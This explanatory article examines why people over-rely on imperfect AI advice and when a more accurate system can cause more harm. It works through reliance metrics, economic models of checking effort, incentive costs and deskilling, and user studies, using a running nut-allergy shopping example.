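# Over-reliance on imperfect AI advice: why a fairly good system can do more harm than a poor one

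## What does it mean to rely too much on AI advice?

People over-rely on an AI system when they accept wrong advice from it, or when they hand it a decision it is not reliable enough to make. Usually the system recommends something and a person decides whether to follow it. For example, a doctor might read a scan with the software's diagnosis beside it, or a lawyer might ask a chatbot for precedents. Organizations often keep a person in this role as a safeguard, assuming they will notice when the system is wrong, but the safeguard fails if that person over-relies on the system.

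In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, suggested that over-reliance may become more harmful as systems improve. They wrote that a language model (a program that generates text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right 50% of the time, because people are more likely to rely heavily on the first, with more serious consequences when it errs. They made this claim in a single sentence, beginning with "arguably", in a long catalogue of possible harms, and cited no experiment for it.

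OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the language model GPT-4 (2023) that over-reliance "likely increases with model capability and reach". It reasoned that as a model improves, its remaining mistakes become harder for an average user to spot, while users trust it more and so challenge it less. OpenAI added that GPT-4's tendency to hedge might make over-reliance worse, because some of its early studies suggested that users came to trust a model that sounded cautious. This too is a forecast, and a weaker one than Weidinger's. People could over-rely more on a better system and still benefit overall, since it makes far fewer errors for them to miss. For the 99% model to do more harm, the loss of checking has to outweigh a fiftyfold drop in errors, or each missed error has to do much more damage.

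### The older argument about automation

The worry about relying too much on automation predates language models by decades. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants and occasionally aircraft. She observed that designers who think human operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operators with the tasks they couldn't automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and a successful system makes people worse at both. Manual skill decays without use, yet operators take over when something has gone wrong and running the plant takes more skill than usual. Operators also monitor a system poorly after it has run acceptably for a long time. And it is absurd to ask them to judge whether the controller is doing the job properly when the company installed it because it does the job better than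 they do.

Bainbridge's last irony comes closest to the 99% claim. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person. But she did not conclude that a worse controller would make a safer plant, and she thought it would be a mistake to raise the computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. She recommended practice, better displays and alarms. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies her notion of irony, a solution that adds to the problem, to the human factors field itself and its standard remedies, including training.

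### The terms, in one example

Suppose a father is shopping for his daughter, who has a nut allergy. He points his phone at each packet, and an app beeps if it detects nuts in the ingredients. If it detects none, it stays silent. He can always read the small print himself, but that takes a minute and he needs his reading glasses. The time and effort needed to find out whether a piece of advice is right is called the **verification cost**.

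**Reliance** is what the shopper does with the app's advice, such as putting a packet in the cart because the app gives no warning, while **trust** is his attitude toward the app. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, similarly defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. The shopper may rely on an app he doubts when the shop closes in ten minutes, or read every label on a quiet morning even though he thinks the app is excellent. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision. Questionnaires about trust, which researchers often use, are therefore poor evidence of over-reliance.

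**Over-reliance**, in the example, is buying biscuits that contain almond flour because the app did not beep. Letting the app order the week's groceries unsupervised would also be over-reliance if it often misreads foreign labels. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses this two-part definition and adds that over-reliance is a behavior and usually unintended. The paper distinguishes it from dependence, a long-run pattern of letting a system do what one could do oneself. If the father has forgotten which ingredients to look for, he depends on the app, even if it has never misled him.

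**Under-reliance**, the opposite mistake, is rejecting correct advice. For example, the app beeps at a cereal bar that contains hazelnuts, but he takes it for a false alarm and buys the bar. Under-reliance can be as dangerous as over-reliance, and it is just as old. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

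**Appropriate reliance** means telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly, a definition that comes from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). The father would buy the safe crackers, leave the cereal bar and notice the almond flour. Both parts of the definition are required, so if he suspects the biscuits but buys them anyway, he has not relied on the advice appropriately.

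**Automation bias** is the tendency to favor a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including evidence that contradicts it. He would show this bias if he saw a picture of an almond on the biscuit packet but trusted the app because it gave no warning. Over-reliance has several other causes. For example, he could have read the label carefully but not known that marzipan contains almonds.

Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An **error of commission** is following wrong advice, as when the app beeps at a cake that contains nutmeg, which is not a nut, and he puts the cake back. An **error of omission** is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as with the almond flour. Which kind is more common depends partly on the design. A system that only gives alarms leaves room for errors of omission, while a chatbot that answers every question mostly produces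 errors of commission. Ibrahim and colleagues note that writers on over-reliance often describe it in terms of errors of commission.

### How researchers measure it

If silence counts as advice, every case falls into one of four cells. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft, lay the cells out in much this way:

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
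|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance on the AI. Rate: right advice accepted ÷ all right advice | Under-reliance. Rate: right advice rejected ÷ all right advice |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance. Rate: wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | Correct self-reliance. Rate: wrong advice rejected ÷ all wrong advice |

Each rate is calculated only from its own row. The over-reliance rate, or **miss rate** (*m*), is the share of the system's errors that the person fails to catch. The system's **error rate** (*p*) is the bottom row as a share of all cases. Multiplying the two gives the frequency of **uncaught errors** (*p* × *m*), the share of all cases in which wrong advice reaches the final decision.

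How often people agree with the system, or end up right, does not show whether they rely on it too much. Suppose the father scans 100 packets, and the app is right on 90 but fails to detect nuts in the other ten. He follows it every time, so his agreement is 100% and 90% of his decisions are correct, but he takes home ten packets with nuts. His sister uses the same app on the same packets but reads labels when something looks odd. She catches eight of the ten errors and, out of caution, also leaves eight safe packets on the shelf, so 90% of her decisions are correct too. She agrees with the app less often than her brother does (84% against 100%), yet her miss rate is 20% and his is 100%.

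The tie is no accident of the numbers. For yes-or-no decisions, the definitions that Schoeffer and colleagues give imply that

final accuracy − AI accuracy = wrong advice rejected − right advice rejected,

with both terms on the right as shares of all cases. A person improves on the system only by catching more errors than he or she introduces. The sister's eight and eight cancel out, and the father's zero and zero do the same.

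People's accuracy can rise even when they get no better at spotting the AI's errors. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right in seven cases out of ten, so someone who accepts all its advice scores 70% and someone who rejects it all scores 30%. Someone who accepts advice at random gains four percentage points of accuracy for every ten-point increase in how often they accept it. A persuasive interface could therefore appear to improve people's judgment when it only makes them accept advice more often.

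*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants received a written explanation along with the AI's advice. Explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the whole gain came from cases where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The overall score doesn't show that participants left about six in ten wrong recommendations uncorrected, with or without explanations.

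The four cells also don't show whether the advice changed the person's decision. The father may have decided that the biscuits were fine before he scanned them, in which case the app's silence changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred when the person's first answer already agrees with the advice. Many experimenters therefore make participants answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards, and look only at cases where the first answer and the advice disagree. A participant who starts out right and gets wrong advice can keep the right answer or switch to the wrong one, and a participant who starts out wrong and gets right advice can switch to the right answer or keep the wrong one.

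When a person and the system independently make the same mistake, the four-cell table counts it as over-reliance, while the stricter method does not count it at all. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used the four-cell table, ten used the stricter method and two used a third approach, so over-reliance figures from different papers are often not comparable. Schoeffer and colleagues object to asking people for a first answer, because many real decisions don't include that step and people may anchor on what they said first.

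### What the table cannot settle

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, think the standard definition runs two different failures together. They define reliance as a rate, the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree:

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

Here *a* is the final decision, *y*^AI the system's recommendation and *y*^H the person's own answer. For Guo and colleagues, someone over-relies when this rate is higher than it would be for an ideal decision-maker with the same information. Suppose the father and the app disagree about 20 packets, and an ideal shopper would side with the app on 15. The father also sides with it on 15, but not the same 15. The table shows both over-reliance and under-reliance. Guo and colleagues would say that he relies on the app as much as he should but is bad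 at telling when it is right. The distinction matters in practice because warning him to be more skeptical would not help. Still, the common measure is acceptance of wrong advice, which is reported in 13 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance in hindsight. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should take the AI's answer, yet the table counts that choice as over-reliance in the one case in 100,000 where the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate if the person accepts advice when the system can be expected to do better, whatever the outcome. That is a fair standard for judging people, but the table is still useful for the claim about the 99% model, which concerns damage. An uncaught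 error does damage whether or not the person was sensible to accept the advice.

The four-cell scheme is also hard to apply to language models, because their answers can be partly right. Passi and colleagues point out that most, if not all, studies of appropriate reliance treat an output as either fully right or fully wrong, and assume that somebody knows which. If the father asks a chatbot for a week of nut-free dinners, he may get six safe recipes and a pesto made with cashews. If he cooks the six and changes the seventh, he has relied on the chatbot exactly as much as he should, but his response fits none of the cells unless someone first splits the answer into seven pieces of advice.

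## Under what conditions does a more accurate system do more harm?

The frequency of uncaught errors is enough to compare two people who use the same app. To compare two systems, one also needs the average loss from an uncaught error (*L*) and the number of times people use each system (*N*):

$$\text{harm per use} = p \times m \times L$$

$$\text{total harm} = N \times p \times m \times L$$

For the father, who catches none of his app's errors, the expected harm is 0.1 × *L* per packet, compared with 0.02 × *L* for his sister, who catches most of them. The formula covers only wrong advice that people follow. It leaves out right advice that they reject and the time they spend checking, which both matter when deciding whether to use the system at all.

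### The 99% system against the 50% system

Take Weidinger's two systems and suppose that people use them equally often, for equally serious decisions. One is wrong in 1% of cases and the other in 50%, so the better one does more harm per use if

$$0.01 \times m_{99} > 0.5 \times m_{50}, \quad \text{or} \quad m_{99} > 50 \times m_{50}.$$

Even if people caught none of the better system's errors, they would have to catch over 98% of the poorer system's for the better system to do more harm. If they caught half of the better system's errors, they would have to catch over 99% of the poorer system's.

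This condition is hard to meet. Catching an error on a yes-or-no question means knowing the right answer, so someone who catches 98% of the errors can answer 98% of those questions without help and hardly needs either system. Easy checking doesn't help meet the condition either, because people will then catch the better system's errors too. The condition is most likely to be met where a check is almost infallible but tedious, such as looking up whether a court case exists. People might do that every time for a system that is wrong half the time, but skip it for one that is nearly always right.

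If people use the better system more often or for higher-stakes decisions, a smaller drop in checking is enough for it to do more total harm. If they use it ten times as often and catch none of its errors, it does more harm as long as they catch over 80% of the poorer system's errors. If each of its errors also does five times as much harm, the two increases cancel out its fiftyfold lower error rate, and it does more total harm as soon as people check it any less carefully than the poorer system. Weidinger and colleagues included more serious consequences in their claim, which usually doesn't hold without them.

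Some evidence suggests that people use better systems more. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people worked with a diagram generator that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less. People plausibly also use better systems for higher-stakes decisions, since nobody would let a system that is wrong half the time choose the dose of a drug. But if total harm rises only because more people use the better system, that is weak evidence against it, because the new users would otherwise have relied on something else that also fails, perhaps their own judgment.

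### How fast checking has to fall

The same reasoning works for any two systems. As the error rate falls, harm per use rises only where the miss rate grows proportionally faster than the error rate shrinks. In calculus terms, treating *m* as a function of *p* and holding *L* fixed, the condition is

$$-\frac{p}{m}\,\frac{dm}{dp} > 1.$$

Suppose a new version of a system cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%, and users missed 30% of the old version's errors. The new version does more harm per use only if users miss more than 60% of its errors. If they already missed more than half of the old version's errors, halving the error rate can't increase the harm per use, because the miss rate would have to rise above 100%.

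Since *m* is at most 1, harm per use is at most *p* × *L*, even if people catch no errors. For the 99% system, that means at most one uncaught error per hundred uses on average. Harm can be low when a system is so bad that people check everything or so good that it rarely makes errors, so the main danger is at intermediate accuracy.

This gives a simple test for an organization considering an upgrade. Suppose its present system is wrong in 20% of cases and staff catch three-quarters of the errors, leaving 5% of cases with an uncaught error. A replacement that is wrong in fewer than 5% of cases will do less harm per use even if staff stop checking. A replacement that is wrong in 10% of cases will do more harm if staff miss over half of its errors. The test fails if the organization also uses the new system for more important decisions.

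### A recruiter who checks less as the system improves

None of this explains why checking should fall fast enough to matter, but economists have offered an explanation based on incentives. *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, describes an early version by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, in which a better AI can hurt a firm if it leads workers to put in less effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua turned the idea into a small mathematical model and tested it on professional recruiters.

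In the model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is suitable, and the system gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. Suitable candidates' scores follow the density *a s*^(*a*−1), and unsuitable candidates' scores follow its mirror image, *a*(1−*s*)^(*a*−1), where *a* is the system's precision. At *a* = 1 every score is equally likely for both groups, so the score doesn't help the recruiter tell them apart. As *a* grows, suitable candidates' scores cluster near 1 and unsuitable candidates' scores near 0.

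The recruiter knows how precise the system is and works out how likely the candidate is to be suitable, given the score. If half of all candidates are suitable, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence) gives

$$P(\text{suitable} \mid s) = \frac{s^{a-1}}{s^{a-1} + (1-s)^{a-1}}.$$

A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and a wrong one 0. The recruiter can also study the application and learn the truth for certain, at a verification cost *C* between 0 and ½. Checking therefore yields 1 − *C*, while following the score yields, on average, the probability of the more likely answer. So the recruiter checks only when the probability that the candidate is suitable lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.2, the recruiter checks when the probability is between 20% and 80% and follows the score otherwise. A more precise system produces more extreme probabilities,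 so the recruiter checks less often.

With even odds and *C* = 0.2, the lower score at which checking stops satisfies *s*/(1−*s*) = 0.25^(1/(*a*−1)). A suitable candidate scores below that point with probability *s*^*a*, and by symmetry an unsuitable one is just as likely to score above the upper cut-off. The share of wrong final decisions is therefore *s*^*a*, while the system working alone would be wrong with probability 0.5^*a*. Five levels of precision give these results:

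| System's accuracy alone | Cases the recruiter checks | Miss rate | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 60% | 16% | 4.0% |
| 82% | 39% | 24% | 4.3% |
| 97% | 6% | 39% | 1.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 45% | 0.04% |

Final decisions are perfect with a useless system, would be perfect with a flawless one, and are worse in between, which is why Dell'Acqua calls their accuracy U-shaped. They are worst when the system is about 80% accurate, with 4.4% of decisions wrong. As the system's accuracy rises from 75% to 82%, its error rate shrinks by a factor of 1.4 while the miss rate grows by a factor of 1.5, so harm rises slightly. Above 82%, the error rate falls much faster than the miss rate can grow, so harm falls.

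The recruiter with the 97% system checks only 6% of applications but still catches 61% of the errors, because wrong scores tend to fall near the middle, where the recruiter looks. This works only if the scores show how sure the system should be. If the system gave only a verdict, with no sign of which verdicts were less certain, the recruiter would check everything when the system was less than 80% accurate and nothing when it was more accurate. An upgrade from 79% to 81% would then raise wrong decisions from zero to 19%, over four times the worst figure in the table. Chatbots that state true and false things in the same confident tone are closer to this case.

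An online fact-checking experiment supports the idea that people save their effort for uncertain cases. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, although they gave its predictions too little weight overall.

### What if checking is not perfect?

Weidinger's claim is literally true for the figures in the table, since even the 99.9% system results in more uncaught errors than the 50% one. But this depends on the assumption that checking never fails. If the recruiter always finds the truth by studying the application, a system can save effort and can add errors, but it can't improve on the recruiter's unaided decisions.

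Dell'Acqua assumed perfect checking to keep the mathematics simple, and notes that with imperfect checking the curve would be J-shaped, with accuracy dipping and then rising to well above its starting point. Suppose that a check gives the right answer 90% of the time, whatever the system's score, and still costs 0.2. The recruiter now checks only when the probability that the candidate is suitable is between 30% and 70%. Working alone, or with the useless system, the recruiter gets 10% of decisions wrong. The error rate rises to 13.0% with the 75% system, then falls to 10.4% with the 82% system and 2.1% with the 97% system. A 99% system would bring it down to about 0.7%.

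So the better system still does more harm than a useless one at accuracies up to about 83%. But for Weidinger's pair the result reverses, because 0.7% is far below 10%. Whether the 99% system is more harmful per use depends mostly on how well people check when they do. The example also assumes that the recruiter's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If both misjudge the same candidates, checking helps even less.

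Assuming that checking is perfect also makes distrust look better than it is. Dell'Acqua proves that people who underestimate the system make more accurate decisions, since their extra checks always find the truth. He points out that this result leaves out people who overrule a system that is more accurate than they are. In reality, this under-reliance makes their decisions less accurate.

### Is the person making a mistake?

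In this model, a recruiter who stops checking is acting sensibly, given how much a mistake and a check each reduce the recruiter's own payoff. Counting both and assuming perfect checking, the average payoff per application rises with each more accurate system in the table, from 0.80 with the useless system to 0.84, 0.88, 0.98 and almost 1.00. The 82% system causes the most errors in the table, but the recruiter would still choose it over the 75% one.

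A more accurate system can do more harm overall when wrong decisions hurt people other than the person making them. Compared with the useless system, the 82% system saves the recruiter 0.12 in checking effort and adds 0.043 wrong decisions per application. It is worse overall only if the total harm from a wrong decision is nearly three times the recruiter's own share. That may easily be true for a hiring firm, and it is likely for a hospital.

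People who misjudge the system may hurt themselves as well. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited capacity among projects. More effort on each project raises its chance of success but leaves time for fewer projects. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a better AI always raises the number of successful projects. If the worker overestimates the AI, improvements within a certain range lower that number. If the worker underestimates it, the number still rises, but more slowly.

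This need not contradict Dell'Acqua, because the two models measure different things. Qi and Wang count total output, including what people do with the time they save, while Dell'Acqua counts the share of decisions that are right. Overestimating the system's accuracy does damage in his model too. A recruiter who has the 75% system but believes it is the 97% one checks 17% of applications instead of 60%, misses 69% of the system's errors and gets 17% of decisions wrong. The average payoff is then 0.79, slightly below the 0.80 a recruiter gets when the system is useless and the recruiter knows it.

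Even a person who puts in full effort can do worse with a stronger system. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) analyzes people who fail to notice that the AI's evidence overlaps with their own and so count it twice. When the overlap is large, a stronger AI gives them more evidence to double-count, and their accuracy can fall. In the Wharton School article *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring of Purdue University says that a team can sometimes do better with a slightly weaker AI trained on information the person doesn't already have.

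People who combine the evidence correctly and without effort never do worse than the better of the two sources alone, which is the rational benchmark in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. Accuracy can therefore drop only if checking takes effort or people misjudge what the advice is worth, and the remedy depends on which is the cause. Telling people the system's true accuracy would help Qi and Wang's overconfident worker, but not Dell'Acqua's recruiter, who already knows it.

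### What it costs to pay people to check

If errors hurt an organization but its staff have to do the work of checking, the organization could pay them more for being right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of Wharton showed in 2025 that this becomes very expensive as the system improves. They call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a more general version. In their model, the system is wrong with probability *p*, and the worker chooses how much effort to put into finding errors. The employer can't see that effort and pays according to whether the final output is correct. In the simplest case, a worker who puts in effort *e* catches an error with probability *e* and bears a cost of *e*²/2. The worker earns a reward *R* for each correct output.

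A little more effort raises the chance of the reward only if the system was wrong, so the gain from it is *R* × *p*. The cost of a little more effort is *e*. The worker stops where the two are equal, which means that the employer must offer

$$R = \frac{e}{p}.$$

Suppose the employer wants the worker to catch 80% of errors. The employer has to pay 1.6 per right output if the system is wrong half the time, and 80 if it is wrong 1% of the time. The effort costs the worker 0.32 in both cases. The rest of the reward is mostly payment for outputs that would have been right anyway.

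An employer may then prefer the worse system. Suppose each uncaught error costs 1,000. With the 50% system, a reward of 2 per task gets the worker to check fully and catch everything. With the 99% system, full checking takes a reward of 100, so it is cheaper to skip checking and lose an average of 10 per task to errors. The 50% system with full checking is therefore the cheapest option. According to Wharton's account of Bastani and Cachon's research, such a firm can put off adopting the better AI, rely on it entirely and accept the occasional failure, or deliberately choose a less reliable one. The last choice again makes sense only if people who check fully catch nearly everything, as Yin and colleagues assume.

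How steeply the price rises depends on how the employer pays. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay is linear (a fixed amount for each right output, say) and workers don't mind risk, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Other schemes, such as a bonus for a flawless batch, may do better. For any scheme based only on accuracy, again with workers who don't mind risk, they prove a minimum that grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*. Going from a 50% system to a 99% one multiplies 1/*p* by 50 but its logarithm by less than seven. Even this minimum grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

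The proof also assumes that pay never falls below zero, which rules out fines. This matters because, in the example with the 99% system, a fine of 80 for each uncaught error would motivate the worker as well as a reward of 80 for each right output. A worker who catches 80% of the errors would miss only two in every thousand tasks, so the fine would average 0.16 per task. But most employees would refuse to risk a fine of 80. Professionals who can lose their license over a mistake already face a similar risk, so the contracting paradox may describe them less well than it describes people who label data for a fee.

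Employers can also avoid the problem by rewarding something other than accuracy on ordinary cases. Yin and colleagues suggest planting sentinel tasks, where the employer knows the advice is wrong. Making errors predictable also helps. Wharton's account recommends AI that is reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. Suppose all the errors of the 99% system fall within a recognizable 5% of cases, where it is wrong one time in five. The reward needed to catch 80% of the errors is then 4 per right output instead of 80, and the employer has to offer it only on those cases.

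### Handing over the whole task

Dell'Acqua's recruiter sees the system's score before deciding whether to check. Workers often make an earlier decision, which is whether to do a task themselves or give it to an AI. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice without assuming that people are perfect. A worker can do the task by hand, delegate it and accept the result, or delegate it, check the result and redo the task if they find an error.

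In the paper's illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer. Suppose the worker is fairly efficient, spending 1.25 in effort to do the task by hand, and can't spot any of the AI's errors. Working by hand gives this worker a payoff of 3.25 and delegating gives 3.1, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating gives 3.8. The worker then delegates, and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%. The worker is better off, but the employer's payoff falls from 7.1 to 6.2, even after counting the share of the saved effort that benefits the employer.

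This worker switches abruptly when the AI's success rate passes about 66%, so a one-percentage-point improvement in the AI can lower final success by nine points. The loss then shrinks as the AI gets better, and disappears when it matches the worker at 75%. As before, the harm occurs only at intermediate accuracy, even though this model does not assume that the person is infallible. Huang and colleagues show that the switch becomes gradual if delegating more of the work takes increasing effort, such as the effort of fitting an AI into part of a task. They also find that quality falls over a wider range of AI accuracy if workers overestimate the AI.

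A worker who is good at detecting errors, by contrast, does better with the more accurate AI. Suppose a worker has the same efficiency but an error-detection ability of 0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1. With the 65% AI, this worker delegates, checks, and catches 56% of the errors. With the 70% AI, the worker makes less effort and catches 53%, but there are fewer errors to catch, so the final success rate rises from about 80% to 82%. Checking declines as the AI improves, but not fast enough to cancel the improvement. In this model, the people most at risk do the work well but are bad at judging someone else's. An organization that looks only at how well its staff did before the AI arrived could easily miss them.

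Systems can also improve without becoming more reliable. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) studies an AI that gives more help when it works but fails as often as before. For example, a writing assistant might go from suggesting sentences to drafting whole reports. People respond by doing less themselves, so when the AI fails they have less of their own work to fall back on. Under some conditions this loss outweighs the gain from the extra help, and average output falls. In the harm formula, *L* rises while *p* stays the same, so comparing accuracy alone would not reveal the fall in output.

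### When people lose the skill to check

So far people could check as well as ever and merely chose to do it less. Over years, they may also become worse at it. *The Institutional Window* (2026) includes a model in which workers gain skill by dealing with the AI's failures and lose it on the cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work a share

$$h = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi p + \gamma}$$

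of all cases themselves, where *φ* is the rate of learning from a failure and *γ* the rate at which skill fades. The share rises as the error rate falls, because a reliable AI provides fewer failures to learn from. If the two rates are equal, workers need to handle 67% of cases when the AI is wrong half the time, and 99% when it is wrong 1% of the time. For radiology the estimate in *The Institutional Window* is over nine cases in ten, which would remove most of the reason for having the AI.

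That conclusion depends heavily on assuming that people learn only when the AI fails. A radiologist presumably also learns something by reading a scan that the AI got right. *The Institutional Window* finds that the required share still rises with reliability unless checking a right answer teaches exactly as much as diagnosing a failure. But the rise may be much smaller. If a right answer teaches half as much as a failure, the required share in the same example rises only from 57% to 66%. The direction of the effect is fairly robust, but its size is guesswork until somebody measures how much people learn from correct advice.

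### More uncaught errors can be worth having

A system that lets through more errors than another one does more harm in the sense of the formula. It may still be the better system to have, because the formula ignores everything that goes right. On average, a use is worthwhile if

$$(\text{uncaught errors} + \text{right advice rejected}) \times L + \text{effort with the system}$$

is less than

$$\text{unaided errors} \times L + \text{effort without it},$$

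where each kind of error is a share of all cases. For simplicity this treats a yes-or-no question and assumes that every wrong decision costs the same.

Suppose that 100,000 people face such a question and would get it wrong 5% of the time on their own. If a system is right 50% of the time, 1,000 of them use it and catch 90% of its errors, which leaves 50 uncaught. If it is right 99% of the time, all 100,000 use it and catch only half of its errors, which leaves 500. By the formula, the better system does ten times as much harm. But with the 50% system, the other 99,000 people decide alone and make 4,950 mistakes, for a total of 5,000. With the 99% system, the total is 500 if nobody rejects right advice. The better system would lose its advantage only if people also rejected right advice in 4.5% of all cases.

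The result could reverse if unaided people were very accurate, or if the system's errors were worse than human ones. In the nut allergy example, an app that makes the father a little less careful could do net harm if he almost never made mistakes when he relied on reading labels. The same app could greatly help a grandfather who can't read the small print.

The comparison should also include time saved, though people will disagree about how much it matters. Huang and colleagues fitted their model to one clinician in a dataset of chest X-ray readings, counting a case as a success if the clinician agreed with the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 17 of 38 cases alone, and the AI alone succeeded in 14. With the AI's help, the clinician succeeded in 15 and took about a third less time. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present the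 exercise as an illustration. If the difference were real, a clinic with a long queue of urgent patients might reasonably accept the lower accuracy to save time, but a clinic with time to spare should not.

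## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

The recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model knows how precise the system is and checks its answers whenever checking is worth the effort. Real users judge a system's reliability from the answers they have seen, and they get busy, tired and bored. They come to trust the system, and their checks find fewer and fewer errors. Its confident wording gives them little reason to doubt it, and eventually their attention drifts.

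### Trust grows from answers people can judge

New users often start out careful. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom described checking the system's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job. That is reasonable up to a point, because a run of right answers is evidence of reliability, but it is weak evidence about rare errors. A system that is right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of getting 20 answers in a row right, and one that is right 95% of the time still has a 36% chance. Someone who has seen 20 right answers can hardly tell which system they have, although the second makes five times as many errors.

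The errors that people miss distort their experience further. If a system is wrong in a fraction *p* of cases and people miss a fraction *m* of its errors, they notice errors in only *p* × (1 − *m*) of cases. For example, if the father's nut-detecting app is wrong on 10% of packets and he misses a fifth of its errors, it seems to him to be wrong 8% of the time. If he gets careless and misses four-fifths of them, it seems to be wrong only 2% of the time. The app hasn't improved, but he now has more reason to trust it and check even less. This continues until something else, such as an allergic reaction, reveals an error.

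People can also judge a chatbot most easily on subjects they know, where they notice mistakes without looking anything up. A nurse who finds it reliable on wound care might then trust it on tax law, where she couldn't spot an error. Trust plausibly carries over like this, but the evidence is indirect. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, which was wrong about half the time. Participants could search the web freely, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of the 199, 82 visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 for none. People looked elsewhere about as often when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, but how often they did so depended heavily on their general trust in chatbots. An increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated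 with about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer.

Participants who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it, perhaps because they knew just enough to find it plausible. For example, one question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The chatbot's wrong answer was the malaria mosquito, which sounds right to anyone who has heard that mosquitoes kill more people than any other animal.

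Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so the chatbot's performance may have influenced the ratings. They also removed people who agreed with every answer and finished within five minutes, which probably makes checking look more common than it was. Visiting ordinary websites did not make participants noticeably more accurate, so people can check often without checking well. However, the researchers had picked questions with confusing search results, and this result may not hold for easier questions.

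### Each check costs the same but finds less

Reading a label takes the father a minute, however good his app is. If he reads every label correctly, he finds an error about every ten minutes when the app is wrong on 10% of packets, and about every 100 minutes when it is wrong on 1%. For the same reason, paying people to check a system gets more expensive per error found as the system improves. Like the recruiter, he should check only if the expected harm from not checking is greater than the effort of checking. With the better app, checking is worthwhile only if a missed error would be at least as bad as losing 100 minutes. This is clearly true of a serious allergic reaction, but not of a spelling mistake in an email to a friend.

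The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they looked less closely when the task mattered little or they were in a hurry, and one said he would not use the output directly if the task was important. But this reasoning only works if people know roughly how often the system is wrong (*p*), and someone who has missed most of its errors will underestimate that. Checking also takes immediate effort every time, but it rarely helps.

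As systems improve, checks find fewer errors but can also take longer, because people give the systems larger jobs, and checking a whole program takes longer than checking one line. A programmer in the same research accepted code because rewriting it himself would have taken too long. Checking was also harder for another programmer, who understood what the code should produce but not all of how it worked.

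People may then settle for an easier check. After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code had a defect that the automatic tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that these tests covered only basic functions, and in 65 of the 71 usable cases, participants checked the code further. But in 23 cases they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these checks produced evidence of the defect. Participants misread that evidence five times. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects.

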